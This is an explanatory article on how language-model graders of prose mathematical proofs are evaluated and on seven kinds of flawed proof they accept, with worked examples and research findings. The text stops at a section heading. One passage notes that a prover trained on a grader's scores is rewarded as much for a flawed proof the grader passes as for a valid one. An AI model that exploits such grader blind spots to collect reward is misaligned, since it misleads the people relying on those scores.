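# Kinds of flawed proof that automated mathematical graders accept

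## What a proof grader does and how its mistakes are counted

A proof grader is a language model that reads a mathematical problem and a proof written in ordinary prose, then returns a verdict on the proof. Researchers use graders to score other language models on benchmarks and to train them. Human experts set the standard for grading, but they are slow. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) required more than 500 hours of expert labour to label 200 solutions step by step, about two and a half hours each. A training run produces far more proofs than any team of experts could read at that pace.

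Graders make mistakes, including passing proofs that prove nothing. These mistakes are hard to measure, partly because "correct" is less clearly defined for a prose proof than for other kinds of mathematical output.

### Answers, formal proofs and prose

A final answer is the easiest thing to check. If a problem asks for a number, a program can compare the model's number with the known one. The main complication is that the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "all real numbers except −4" and a union of two intervals. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare answers, and it agreed with human checkers almost every time.

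But wrong reasoning can produce a right answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. Many problems also have no answer to compare. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad: for fixed positive integers k and d, prove that for every sufficiently large odd n, all the digits of n<sup>k</sup> in base 2n exceed d. The problem states the conclusion, so a grader can only check the argument.

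A computer can completely check an argument written in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel tests every inference. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) say this works because each step has exactly one meaning and because the proof splits into units with explicit premises and conclusions, which the checker can test one at a time.

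As Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Magenta*, the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement matches the problem posed in words. If the translation adds an assumption that makes the theorem trivial, Lean will still accept the proof, but it will have certified a different theorem. Magenta, their system for solving problems in prose and then proving the answers in Lean, therefore uses a language model to compare the two statements, so the process again depends on judgment.

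Formalisation is getting easier, at least for competition problems. Magenta solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) this way. But Barkallah and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that formalising research mathematics can take months or years of expert effort. Even a successful formalisation may not settle whether the prose was a proof. Magenta's prover uses the prose solution as a plan, and it can fill gaps in that plan. The theorem is then certainly true, but the prose that a grader would have marked still has the gaps.

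Grading a prose proof requires judgment because every prose proof leaves out steps. For example, nobody would object to the sentence "since n² is even, n is even" in a university student's proof that √2 is irrational. But the same sentence would prove nothing as an answer to an exercise that asks for a proof of exactly that fact. The grader has to decide whether a competent reader could supply the missing step, and whether the problem allows the writer to omit it.

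Benchmark labels reflect the designers' decision about how serious an error must be to fail a proof. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) required expert annotators to separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip of notation. Barkallah and colleagues let the user set the strictness by describing in words how serious an error must be.

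Experts do not always agree with each other either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts score 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Ma and colleagues found 87.5% agreement within one point on the solutions that more than one expert marked. Since studies of graders treat the expert's mark as correct, some of a grader's apparent mistakes are disagreements about what score a solution deserves.

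### What goes in and what comes out

The grader always receives the problem and the proof. It may also receive a reference solution (a correct solution for comparison), a marking scheme (the points to award or deduct for each part), or both. Ma and colleagues tested graders with both, with either one alone, and with neither. Ospanov and colleagues call the setting with both "Full" and the setting with neither "Blind".

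A marking scheme is quite specific. One that Ma and colleagues reproduce concerns a problem about showing that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. It awards 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving a lemma about such polynomials. It caps the score at 5 if the lemma is flawed and gives nothing for merely stating theorems. (A language model wrote these schemes; experts judged about 85% of them reasonable.)

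A valid proof can take a different approach from the grading scheme, so the grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tells the grader to treat the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script". A prompt from *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) includes no reference at all, so the grader must work out from the problem alone what a proof needs.

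With that prompt, the grader must return an integer from 0 to 7, a written assessment and a list of specific errors. The 0–7 scale comes from the IMO. Luong and colleagues simplify it to four values: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for a worthless one. Other graders return only accept or reject.

Researchers use different cut-offs to turn points into a verdict, even on the same data. Two studies use IMO-GradingBench, the collection of 1,000 expert-graded proofs that Luong and colleagues released. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, counts a 6 or a 7 as a pass. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, count only a 7 as correct in their main analysis. So if a grader accepts a proof that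 an expert gave 6 points, Grayzel counts the acceptance as correct, while Naik, Shabadi and colleagues count it as a mistake. This matters for any study of defects, because a 6 usually means that the expert found a small but real one.

Most of these graders give one verdict on the entire text, which is called whole-proof grading. Pandit and colleagues also ask for a verdict on each step, and they count a solution as wrong if any step is wrong.

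The score can also serve as a training reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to give 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. They then trained a second model to write proofs that the grader scores highly. A flawed proof that scores 1 therefore earns the same reward as a valid proof with the same score.

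### Rates of error

A grader can go wrong in two directions. A false acceptance is a proof that the grader passes and experts judge invalid. A false rejection is a proof that the grader fails and experts judge valid. The usual measures count the successes instead, as in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid proofs that the grader accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. Balanced F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

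Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR ÷ (TPR + TNR)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A grader with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 50% has a balanced F1 of about 64%. The ordinary average, which Naik and colleagues call "balanced accuracy", is 70%. A grader that accepts everything has a balanced F1 of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The name "F1" can be confusing because it refers to two different measures. In most of statistics, F1 combines precision (here, the share of accepted proofs that are valid) with recall (here, the TPR), and Grayzel reports that version. Pandit and colleagues point out that ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, uses "F1" for what they call balanced F1.

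Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the experts', is a poor guide when most of the proofs are valid or most are flawed. In a sample of 200 proofs that Grayzel used, experts had passed fewer than three in ten, so a grader that failed every proof without reading it would agree with them 71.5% of the time. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, make the same point about research problems, where valid solutions are even rarer.

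Their paper also shows how much depends on the supply of proofs. Let p be the share of valid proofs among those that reach the grader. For every valid proof it accepts, the total number it accepts is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) ÷ (p × TPR).

Suppose a grader has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80%, and reads 1,000 proofs. If half of them are valid, it accepts 450 valid proofs and 100 flawed ones, so 18% of the proofs it accepts are flawed. If only 50 are valid, it accepts 45 valid proofs and 190 flawed ones, so 81% are flawed. The share rises because more of the proofs it reads are flawed, even though its error rates are the same.

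Published figures for the reliability of an accepted proof depend on what share of the graded proofs were valid. Grayzel's strictest rule accepts a proof only if three models all pass it, and experts had failed roughly one in seven of the proofs it accepted. About a third of the proofs in that collection were valid. On harder problems, with a smaller share of valid proofs, the same error rates would mean that a larger share of accepted proofs were flawed.

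The TNR counts the rejection of a flawed proof as correct even when the grader cites an error that is not there and misses the real one. When Kong and colleagues scored graders a second time, comparing their written reasons as well as their verdicts with the experts', the average TNR fell by 12.3 percentage points. A TNR based on verdicts alone is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often a grader finds what is wrong.

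### Two meanings of "false positive"

Papers in this field use opposite terms for an accepted flawed proof. Grayzel, Kong and colleagues, and Shao and colleagues all call it a "false positive" because the grader's positive verdict was false. Barkallah and colleagues call it a "false negative" because they treat the grader as a detector of errors, so "contains error" is the positive result. Naik and colleagues also call it a false negative.

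Papers on proof grading use "false negative" in opposite senses. Nie and colleagues aim for a low false negative rate, by which they mean rejecting few valid proofs. Naik and colleagues report that small models have high false negative rates, meaning that these models accept many flawed proofs. The meaning of "recall" also varies. Grayzel uses it for the share of valid proofs that a grader accepts, while Barkallah and colleagues use it for the share of errors that a grader finds. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion because they describe what the grader did.

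### Miss rate and share of misses

The rates so far cover all flawed proofs together. To find out which defects graders catch, we have to sort the flawed proofs by defect, and there are two ways to do this.

Suppose experts collect 100 flawed proofs. In 80 of them, the defect is an unproved step, a claim that the argument relies on without proof. The other 20 are circular, meaning they assume the conclusion. A grader reads all 100 and accepts 34.

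| Defect | Flawed proofs | Accepted | Miss rate | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved step | 80 | 24 | 30% | 71% |
| Circular argument | 20 | 10 | 50% | 29% |

The miss rate for a defect is the fraction of proofs with that defect that the grader accepts. The share of misses is the fraction of all wrongly accepted proofs that have that defect. The grader has a higher miss rate for circular arguments, accepting half of them but fewer than a third of the unproved steps. Unproved steps still have the largest share of misses in the last column, 24 of 34, because there were four times as many of them as circular arguments.

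Reverse the mix, with 20 unproved steps and 80 circular arguments, and keep the miss rates as they are. The grader now accepts 6 of the first and 40 of the second, and the unproved steps' share of misses drops from 71% to 13%. The two quantities are linked:

share of misses = (share of flawed proofs with the defect × its miss rate) ÷ overall miss rate

For unproved steps in the original example, that is 0.80 × 0.30 ÷ 0.34, or 0.71. Converting a share of misses to a miss rate therefore requires counting all the flawed proofs that had the defect, including those the grader rejected.

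Many published tables don't count the flawed proofs that the grader caught. Kong and colleagues sort the flawed proofs that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted and attribute 66% of them to reasoning errors. Because their table covers only accepted proofs, it doesn't show whether reasoning errors are hard for GPT-5.5 to spot or simply common. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a manual check of disputed verdicts found ten wrongly accepted solutions, all of which omitted an important step. That result doesn't show how many solutions with an omitted step the grader caught.

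Someone who relies on a particular grader to check proofs from a particular source can use shares of misses to judge which flaws to expect among the proofs it passes. But the shares are a bad basis for saying that one kind of flaw is harder to detect than another.

Miss rates are easiest to measure when researchers plant the defects themselves, because they then know how many there are. For *Theoria* (2026), researchers planted a hidden premise, an assumption that the proof uses but never states or justifies, in each of 32 proofs. A grader that judged each proof as a whole caught 20 and missed 12, a miss rate of 37.5% for that defect. However, Pandit and colleagues warn that planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own.

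## The recurring defects, with a short example of each

Seven defects recur in studies of flawed proofs: unproved steps, omitted cases, hidden premises, generalisation from examples, circular reasoning, misapplied or invented theorems, and changes to the problem. Published classifications use other names and draw some boundaries differently, and one proof can have several defects. Measuring how often graders miss each defect requires definitions precise enough that two readers would classify the same proof the same way.

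When a flawed argument reaches a true conclusion, the conclusion has no counterexample, so a reader can find the defect only by examining the argument.

### Unproved steps

An unproved step is a claim that the proof depends on but does not justify, whether it is introduced with "clearly" or merely stated. Suppose a problem asks for the largest value of a² + b², where a and b are at least 0 and a + b = 2.

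> By symmetry, a² + b² is clearly largest when a = b. This gives a = b = 1, so the largest value is 2.

The first sentence is false, because a = 2 and b = 0 give 4. Symmetry means only that swapping a and b leaves the total unchanged, not that the total is largest when a = b.

Now suppose the problem asks for the smallest value, and replace "largest" with "smallest" throughout. The answer, 2, is now correct, but the argument is no better, since the same appeal to symmetry has just produced a false answer. The missing step is one line of algebra. When a + b = 2,

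a² + b² = 2 + (a − b)²/2.

A square is never negative, so the total is smallest when a = b. The same line gives the largest value, 4, when one of the numbers is 0.

Trying a few values exposes the false version, but it doesn't reveal the missing reason in the true version, because every value agrees with the claim. To notice that, the reader has to stop at "clearly", try to write out the reason, and see that the text doesn't contain any of it.

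Models make the same mistake in longer arguments. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) asked seven evaluators with Olympiad or doctoral backgrounds to mark model solutions to problems shortlisted for the IMO. One problem concerns a network of 2019 users. If A is friends with B and C, who are not friends with each other, an "event" can make B and C friends and end A's friendship with both. The task is to prove that, from a given starting network, some sequence of events leaves everyone with at most one friend. The model proposed applying events to anyone who still had two or more friends, and asserted that this would always be possible. This is false, because three mutual friends with no other friends have two friends each, and no event can change that. The whole difficulty of the problem is choosing events so that the network never reaches such a dead end, and a proof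 has to do this.

Research-level proofs can have the same defect in more technical language. First Proof is a set of ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own research. One asks whether two probability measures are equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes a proof by Gemini 2.5 Flash that they are equivalent, when in fact they are not. The proof relies on the claim that one of the measures is equivalent to a simpler one. The model called this claim "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", but it is false in three dimensions, the setting of the question. The rest of the proof follows correctly from it.

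### When a proof may leave a step out

Since every prose proof leaves out some steps, the definition needs a standard for acceptable omissions. Mathematicians don't fully share such a standard.

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave eight research-active mathematicians several arguments for the statement that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. He told them the arguments were written by students in an introductory proof course. One argument went from n·n = 3x straight to "Thus, 3|n" (3 divides n). All eight mathematicians recognized that the step could be justified by the fact that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Five nevertheless judged the proof invalid, two judged it valid, and one declined to decide.

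They agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about what the student was entitled to assume. One reasoned that nobody would set this problem to students who already had the theorem about primes, so the student must have needed to justify the step. Another said the proof was valid if the student had seen the theorem and probably not otherwise. Weber separates a theorem's content (whether it is true) from its status (whether the writer's community has good reason to treat it as established), and a step can be acceptable on the first count but not the second.

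Who wrote a proof can also affect whether a mathematician accepts it. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, showed nine mathematicians three abbreviated proofs, first as a colleague's work and then as a student's. Most accepted the colleague's version and were more critical of the same text from a student. Some also varied their standard with the type of assignment and the student's level. One would give full marks to an abbreviated proof in an exam but might object to it in homework. Another would accept an omission from a student of real analysis but found it less convincing from a beginner. One mathematician had no problem with the jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", reasoning that anyone who wrote the rest of the proof would understand it.

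Published research has gaps as well. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers. She found that mathematicians often leave gaps on purpose, and that refereeing limits how many gaps of certain kinds reach print.

Larger surveys have had mixed results on how far the disagreement extends. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians about one purported proof in undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually stood by their verdict after seeing an objection other mathematicians had raised, which suggests they had applied a different standard rather than simply overlooked the problem.

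By contrast, Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found a strong consensus on typical proofs among 94 mathematicians. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% of the 94 accepted each of two textbook-style proofs, and more than 98% rejected an argument based only on empirical evidence, but 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a purely visual one. Disagreement therefore seems to be concentrated on certain kinds of argument. An expert's verdict is solid evidence when an ordinary proof contains a plain error, but it depends more on the individual expert when the only fault is an omitted step.

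These studies lead to a workable standard. A writer may omit a step if it is true, the intended reader could routinely derive it from results the problem allows, and it is not the point of the exercise. By this standard, the claim that a² + b² is smallest at a = b could pass as a minor step in a long Olympiad proof, but not as the answer to a problem that asks for that minimum.

A model answering a set problem is in the same position as Weber's students, because the reader usually expects the statement to be true and wants to know whether the text proves it. This is a reason to hold the text to the stricter standard that mathematicians apply to students. But if the grading prompt gives only the problem, the grader has to guess which theorems the writer may assume, and the mathematicians in Weber's study found that hard.

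### Omitted cases

An omitted case is a possibility that the argument had to cover but did not. Suppose a problem asks for all functions f on the real numbers such that f(x)² = x² for every x.

> For every x, f(x)² = x², so f(x) = x or f(x) = −x. Hence either f(x) = x for all x, or f(x) = −x for all x.

The first sentence is correct, but the second doesn't follow from it, because the choice between x and −x can differ between values of x. The answer omits other functions that satisfy the condition. One is |x|, which equals x when x is positive and −x when x is negative. Another equals −x at x = 7 and x everywhere else. If f also has to be continuous, exactly four functions work: x, −x, |x| and −|x|.

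The error is easy to miss because the two sentences use almost the same words, but the first allows a different choice for each x and the second requires a single choice for all x. Checking for the error means trying to build a function that satisfies the first sentence and violates the second. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example under the name "wrong division". The proof treats functions as always positive, always zero or always negative, so it leaves out functions that change sign.

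Sometimes the omitted case contains nearly everything. One problem in the collection that Mahdavi and colleagues used asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers such that

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all integers a and b.

A model tried functions of the form f(n) = kn + c and correctly found that f(n) = 0 and f(n) = 2n + c work. It then dismissed all other functions on the grounds that they would lead to complicated conditions that are hard to satisfy. The final answer is right, but the solution doesn't prove that no other functions work. The missing argument is short. Setting a = 0 gives f(f(b)) = f(0) + 2f(b). Substituting this back into the equation leads to f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0), so f must have the form kn + c.

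A proof sometimes contains a clue that another case should follow. One argument in Weber's study begins by assuming that n² is odd, although the problem doesn't say so. One mathematician inferred that the writer was splitting the proof into cases and looked down the page for the even case before reading on. Without such a clue, the reader has to list the possible cases independently and check them against the proof. Writers often omit end points. Guo and colleagues give the example of a writer who claims that √x is differentiable for all x from 0 to 1 without checking x = 0, where it is not.

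### Hidden premises

A hidden premise is an assumption that a proof uses but never states or justifies. Cancelling a factor that may be zero is the standard example.

> We want all real solutions of x² = 5x. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 5, so 5 is the only solution.

The division is valid only if x is not 0, but x = 0 is a solution. The text doesn't state this condition, so a reader has to check when each operation is allowed. Division requires a nonzero divisor, and taking a logarithm requires a positive quantity. Guo and colleagues add examples from calculus, such as differentiating a function that the proof has shown only to be continuous.

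This defect overlaps with the omitted case, since the premise x ≠ 0 excludes the case x = 0, and a study could reasonably file the argument under either heading. They can be usefully distinguished by where the repair begins. The reader starts from an operation in the proof and asks what it requires if a premise is hidden, but starts from the problem and asks what the proof has to cover if a case is omitted.

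A less obvious version turns on the word "zero" itself. In an exchange between davichu and Primeniyazidayi (2025), in *fe solution too simple*, a thread on the forum Art of Problem Solving, the first user posts a solution to this problem: find all functions f on the real numbers with

f(f(x) + y) = f(x² − y) + 4f(x)y for all x and y.

The solution states that the constant function 0 works, then assumes f is not that function. Two valid substitutions give f(x)² = f(x)x² for every x. The solution then divides by f(x), "since f(x) ≠ 0", and concludes that f(x) = x².

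If f is not the constant function 0, then f(x) is nonzero for at least one x, but the writer can divide by f(x) only at those x where it is nonzero. The equation shows only that, for each x separately, f(x) is either 0 or x². The second user replies that the writer must first prove that f(x) = 0 only when x = 0, or avoid the "pointwise trap" some other way.

This is the same trap as in the f(x)² = x² example, except that here the answer happens to be right. To repair the proof, suppose f(a) = 0 for some a other than 0. Putting x = a in the original equation gives f(y) = f(a² − y) for every y. If f(y) is not 0, then f(y) = y² and f(a² − y) = (a² − y)². These are equal only when y = a²/2, so f is zero everywhere except possibly at b = a²/2. If f(b) were nonzero, putting x = b would give f(b² + y) − f(b² − y) = 4b²y. The right side is nonzero for every y except 0, but the left side is nonzero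 for at most two values of y. This is impossible, so f is the constant function 0. The repair is longer than the passage it fixes, which is a good reason not to treat the division as a routine omission.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee use "premise smuggling" for both unproved steps and hidden premises. Their "fundamental result" is an unproved step, because the model stated the claim openly. Another proof of the same question has a hidden premise. It expands a power of a shifted random field using the ordinary algebraic formula, without stating that the formula is valid here. The shift also changes certain correction terms, so the formula fails without further work.

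### Generalising from examples

This defect consists in checking some instances of a claim and concluding that it holds for all of them.

> For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the expression n² + n + 41 equals 41, 43, 47 and 53, all of which are prime. It continues to give primes up to n = 39. Therefore n² + n + 41 is prime for every n ≥ 0.

Everything before "therefore" is true, but the forty cases checked do not establish the claim. At n = 40, the expression n² + n + 41 equals 40 × 41 + 41 = 41², which is not prime.

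Mahdavi and colleagues give an example in which the conclusion is true but the writer checks only a few cases. To prove that 3<sup>2n</sup> − 1 is always divisible by 8, the writer calculates 8, 80 and 728 for n = 1, 2 and 3. The claim can be proved by noting that 3<sup>2n</sup> is 9<sup>n</sup>, and that 9<sup>n</sup> − 1 is always a multiple of 9 − 1. They also reproduce a model's solution to a problem about a labyrinth of n straight walls, which asks how many knights one can always place so that no two can meet. The model found answers of 2, 3 and 4 for one, two and three walls, then wrote down n + 1 as the general answer.

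Examples have legitimate uses in proofs. If a statement has only finitely many cases, checking them all proves it. Davies and colleagues used a proof about the last digit of an even number n that needs five calculations, one for each possible ending (0, 2, 4, 6 or 8). Each calculation covers all the even numbers with that ending. A single example can also show why a statement is true in general, if the reasoning doesn't depend on the particular number. One mathematician in Weber's study tested a formula about divisors on 8, whose divisors pair up as 1 × 8 and 2 × 4. He noticed that each pair has one member below √8 and one above, and saw that this would be true in general.

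So a reader has to find the step where the argument goes from the checked cases to all the others, and ask what justifies it. The prime example has no justification for this step.

Readers who use examples to check a step in a proof can confuse whether the step is true with whether the writer has proved it, and a grader has to decide both. Weber recorded 77 occasions on which a mathematician paused over a claim and then accepted it with some explanation. On 19 of them, the explanation rested on examples alone. One mathematician accepted a general claim about even powers of 3 after calculating only that 3² + 1 = 10. Such a calculation can be a sensible way to decide whether a step is plausible, but it gives evidence for the step, not a proof of it.

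### Circular reasoning

A circular argument uses the statement it is supposed to prove. A common form starts from the claim and derives something true. Let a and b be at least 0.

> We want to show that a + b ≥ 2√(ab). Squaring gives a² + 2ab + b² ≥ 4ab. Subtracting 4ab gives (a − b)² ≥ 0, which is true. So the claim holds.

As written, this shows that the claim implies a true statement. False claims do that too:

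> We want to show that 1 = −1. Squaring gives 1 = 1, which is true. So the claim holds.

We can see the difference by reading each argument from the last line to the first. In the argument for the inequality, the last line, (a − b)² ≥ 0, is true. Adding 4ab gives (a + b)² ≥ 4ab. Because a + b is at least 0, taking square roots gives a + b ≥ 2√(ab). Every step reverses, and the reversed argument is a proof. In the other argument, the last line, 1 = 1, doesn't imply 1 = −1, because two different numbers can have the same square.

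The condition on a and b is essential. If a = b = −1, the claim becomes −2 ≥ 2, which is false, yet both inequalities that the argument derives from it are true. A reader therefore has to check whether each line implies the one before it, rather than approve the argument just because it ends in a true statement or reject it just because it begins with the claim. Some graders would deduct a point for writing the proof backwards, and others would accept it if the writer said the steps were reversible.

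In a more direct form, the proof assumes its conclusion. One argument in Weber's study begins with a number n whose square is a multiple of 3 and continues "Then n = 3m", which is the statement to prove. All eight mathematicians rejected it, one of them as soon as he read that line.

Circularity is harder to find when a lemma restates the theorem in other words.

> **Lemma.** No positive whole numbers p and q satisfy p² = 2q². *Proof.* If they did, p/q would equal √2, which is irrational.
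>
> **Theorem.** √2 is irrational. *Proof.* If √2 were a fraction p/q, then p² would equal 2q², contradicting the lemma.

Each inference is valid, but the lemma and the theorem depend on each other. If the writer proved the lemma independently, for instance by comparing how many times 2 divides each side, the whole argument would be correct. In a long proof the two passages may be pages apart, so a reader has to track what each lemma's proof relies on.

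Mahdavi and colleagues found a subtler example in a model's solution. The model had to prove that a polynomial P(x, y, z) depends only on the quantity t = x² + y² + z² − xyz, given that P stays the same under three transformations of its variables. It correctly checked that t also stays the same under these transformations, but then concluded that P must depend only on t, which is the statement it had to prove.

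A simpler case shows that the reasoning doesn't support the conclusion. Swapping x and y changes neither xy nor x + y. But xy doesn't depend only on x + y, because the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) have the same sum and different products. Mahdavi and colleagues classify the model's solution as circular. One could equally call its last sentence an unproved step, so researchers who agree about the proof could still report different totals for the two defects.

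### Misapplied and invented theorems

A proof misapplies a theorem when it uses the theorem where its conditions don't hold. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval (one that includes both its end points) has a largest and a smallest value there.

> The function f(x) = x is continuous for 0 < x < 1. By the extreme value theorem, it has a largest value on this interval.

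The second sentence fails. The values of f come as close to 1 as we like, but f has no largest value because the interval doesn't include x = 1. The conclusion would be true for f(x) = x(1 − x) on the same interval, since that function is largest at x = ½, but the theorem still wouldn't prove it.

Looking up the theorem's name confirms only that it exists. The reader must also recall its full statement and check that the proof meets each condition, which can require expertise. In another of the proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined, the model applies a known integral formula from number theory to an integral with an extra factor, as though the factor made no difference, even though its effect was the point of the question.

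Some proofs rely on an invented theorem, which has a plausible name or is stated confidently. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of a proof that the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. The writer cites a nonexistent "Harmonic Square Root Theorem", by which the first n terms add up to roughly 2√n. For n = 100 this formula gives more than 20, while the true sum is about 5.2. The proof's conclusion is still correct, but the sum grows roughly as the natural logarithm of n.

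Invented results often have no name. Weber tested eight mathematicians with a flawed proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4. The proof relies on the false claim that every number with that remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor, 3, does not. All eight mathematicians rejected the proof, although the theorem is true.

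A model-generated solution reproduced by Mahdavi and colleagues contains an invented fact and a second error. The problem concerns n blocks, each of weight at least 1, with total weight 2n. The invented fact is that if two selections of blocks have different total weights, those totals differ by at least 1. Blocks of weight 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.5 are a counterexample, since the first two differ by only 0.5. The second error is to treat "at least 1 apart" as "at most 1 apart", so the argument would fail even if the invented fact were true. A reader who found either error would reject the proof, but one who found only the first would classify it differently from one who found only the second.

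Some flawed proofs attribute invented lemmas to a real paper. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report that mathematicians described such answers in their comments on the First Proof results. Checking that the paper exists would not reveal the error, so a reader would have to look for the lemma in the paper.

The opposite mistake is to treat an unfamiliar theorem as an invented one. Guo and colleagues compared a Gemini 2.5 Pro grader with human markers and found that it was sometimes too strict, and could mark a proof as incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even correctly. A reader can settle whether the theorem exists by finding a source or a proof, but whether the writer may rely on it again depends on its status.

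### Changed problems

A proof changes the problem when it establishes a statement that doesn't imply the one asked for. Suppose the task is to find the smallest N such that any N whole numbers include two whose difference is a multiple of 5.

> Division by 5 leaves one of five remainders. Among any six whole numbers, two must therefore have the same remainder, and their difference is a multiple of 5. So N = 6.

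The answer is correct and every sentence before the last is true. But the argument shows that six numbers are enough without showing that five can be too few. That takes one more line stating that no two of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 differ by a multiple of 5.

The same kind of argument can give a wrong answer:

> There are ten possible last digits, so among any eleven whole numbers, two must have the same last digit. Their difference is a multiple of 10, and therefore also of 5. So N = 11.

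Eleven numbers are indeed enough. They are more than enough, and nothing in the argument addresses whether a smaller number would do.

Guo and colleagues give two other common substitutions. One is proving only that A implies B when the problem asks for a proof that each implies the other. The other is proving that the terms of an infinite series shrink to zero when the problem asks for a proof that its sum is finite. The terms of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … shrink to zero, but the sum is infinite.

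A proof can also change the objects in the problem. One First Proof question asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution and ruled out trivial constructions. According to Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, the model used a standard method that builds the process from the desired distribution, an approach the question had excluded. In some attempts it also replaced the polynomials in the question with a better-known family. Its solution was then to a different problem with a known answer.

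Changing a problem is harmless if the new statement is stronger. For example, a proof that finds the smallest N that works also proves that such an N exists. To check for a harmful change, a reader has to write down exactly what the problem requires and what the proof establishes, then see whether the second implies the first. Words such as "smallest", "all", "only" and "if and only if" need particular attention because each usually requires a separate part of the proof.

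### Defects in a line and defects of absence

With some defects, the reader can point to a sentence that is false or doesn't follow from what came before, and can often refute it with a single counterexample. These defects include the claim that a² + b² is largest at a = b, the Harmonic Square Root Theorem, and the use of the extreme value theorem on an open interval.

Ordinary calculation mistakes are usually visible too, but they can be easy to miss. Mahdavi and colleagues construct an example in which a writer correctly shows that the cube root of xyz is at most 2, then squares instead of cubing and concludes that xyz is at most 4. Their explanation of the error first gives the bound correctly as 8, then incorrectly as 27.

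Other proofs are defective because a necessary part is missing. In the proof that six whole numbers are enough, every sentence before the conclusion is true, so a reader who checks them one at a time will approve each one. To find the defect, the reader has to know that a proof about the smallest N needs two parts and notice that the second, showing that five numbers are not enough, is missing.

The same kind of defect can appear as a false statement or as an omission, depending on how the writer words it. The f(x)² = x² argument omits a case, but it also contains a false sentence, the one beginning with "Hence". A writer who showed that x and −x both satisfy the equation and stopped there would omit the same functions without writing anything false. Unproved steps vary similarly. A counterexample can expose an unproved claim that is false, but if the claim is true, the only flaw is the missing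 argument.

Seven of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study read each proof in two stages. They first examined its structure, mainly by asking what the writer was assuming and whether those assumptions suited the method of proof, and then checked the individual lines. They looked for a missing even case in the first stage. A grader that skips this stage and judges each line only against those before it has no line to mark wrong when a case is missing.

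Proofs in advanced work can also omit a necessary step. In one First Proof answer that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee discuss, the model had to smooth a surface made of flat pieces. It correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner, but never checked that the separate adjustments agreed where they overlapped. The mathematician who posed the question said that such a gap is particularly treacherous because the proof looks complete.

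Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tested how often a proof's wording reveals such defects. They searched eight proofs for phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument", and had a language model judge whether each flagged sentence was an important claim without support. They also read the proofs themselves and found at least one such claim or hidden assumption in each. The search detected a defect in four of the eight proofs. The other four used a theorem or formula outside the setting where it holds, without any telltale phrase. The researchers estimate that checking each named theorem's conditions against its use in the proof would have caught three of these four errors. The fourth, in the expansion of the shifted random field, involved no named theorem.

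## How often each defect appears in model proofs

Most of the evidence on how common each defect is comes from people who read many model proofs and recorded their defects. Researchers published four such studies in 2025, mainly on competition, exam and textbook problems. In 2026, mathematicians began to do the same for problems from their own research. The studies classify defects differently and mostly show the shares as charts, so they support a rough ranking better than exact rates.

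### Olympiad proofs in 2025

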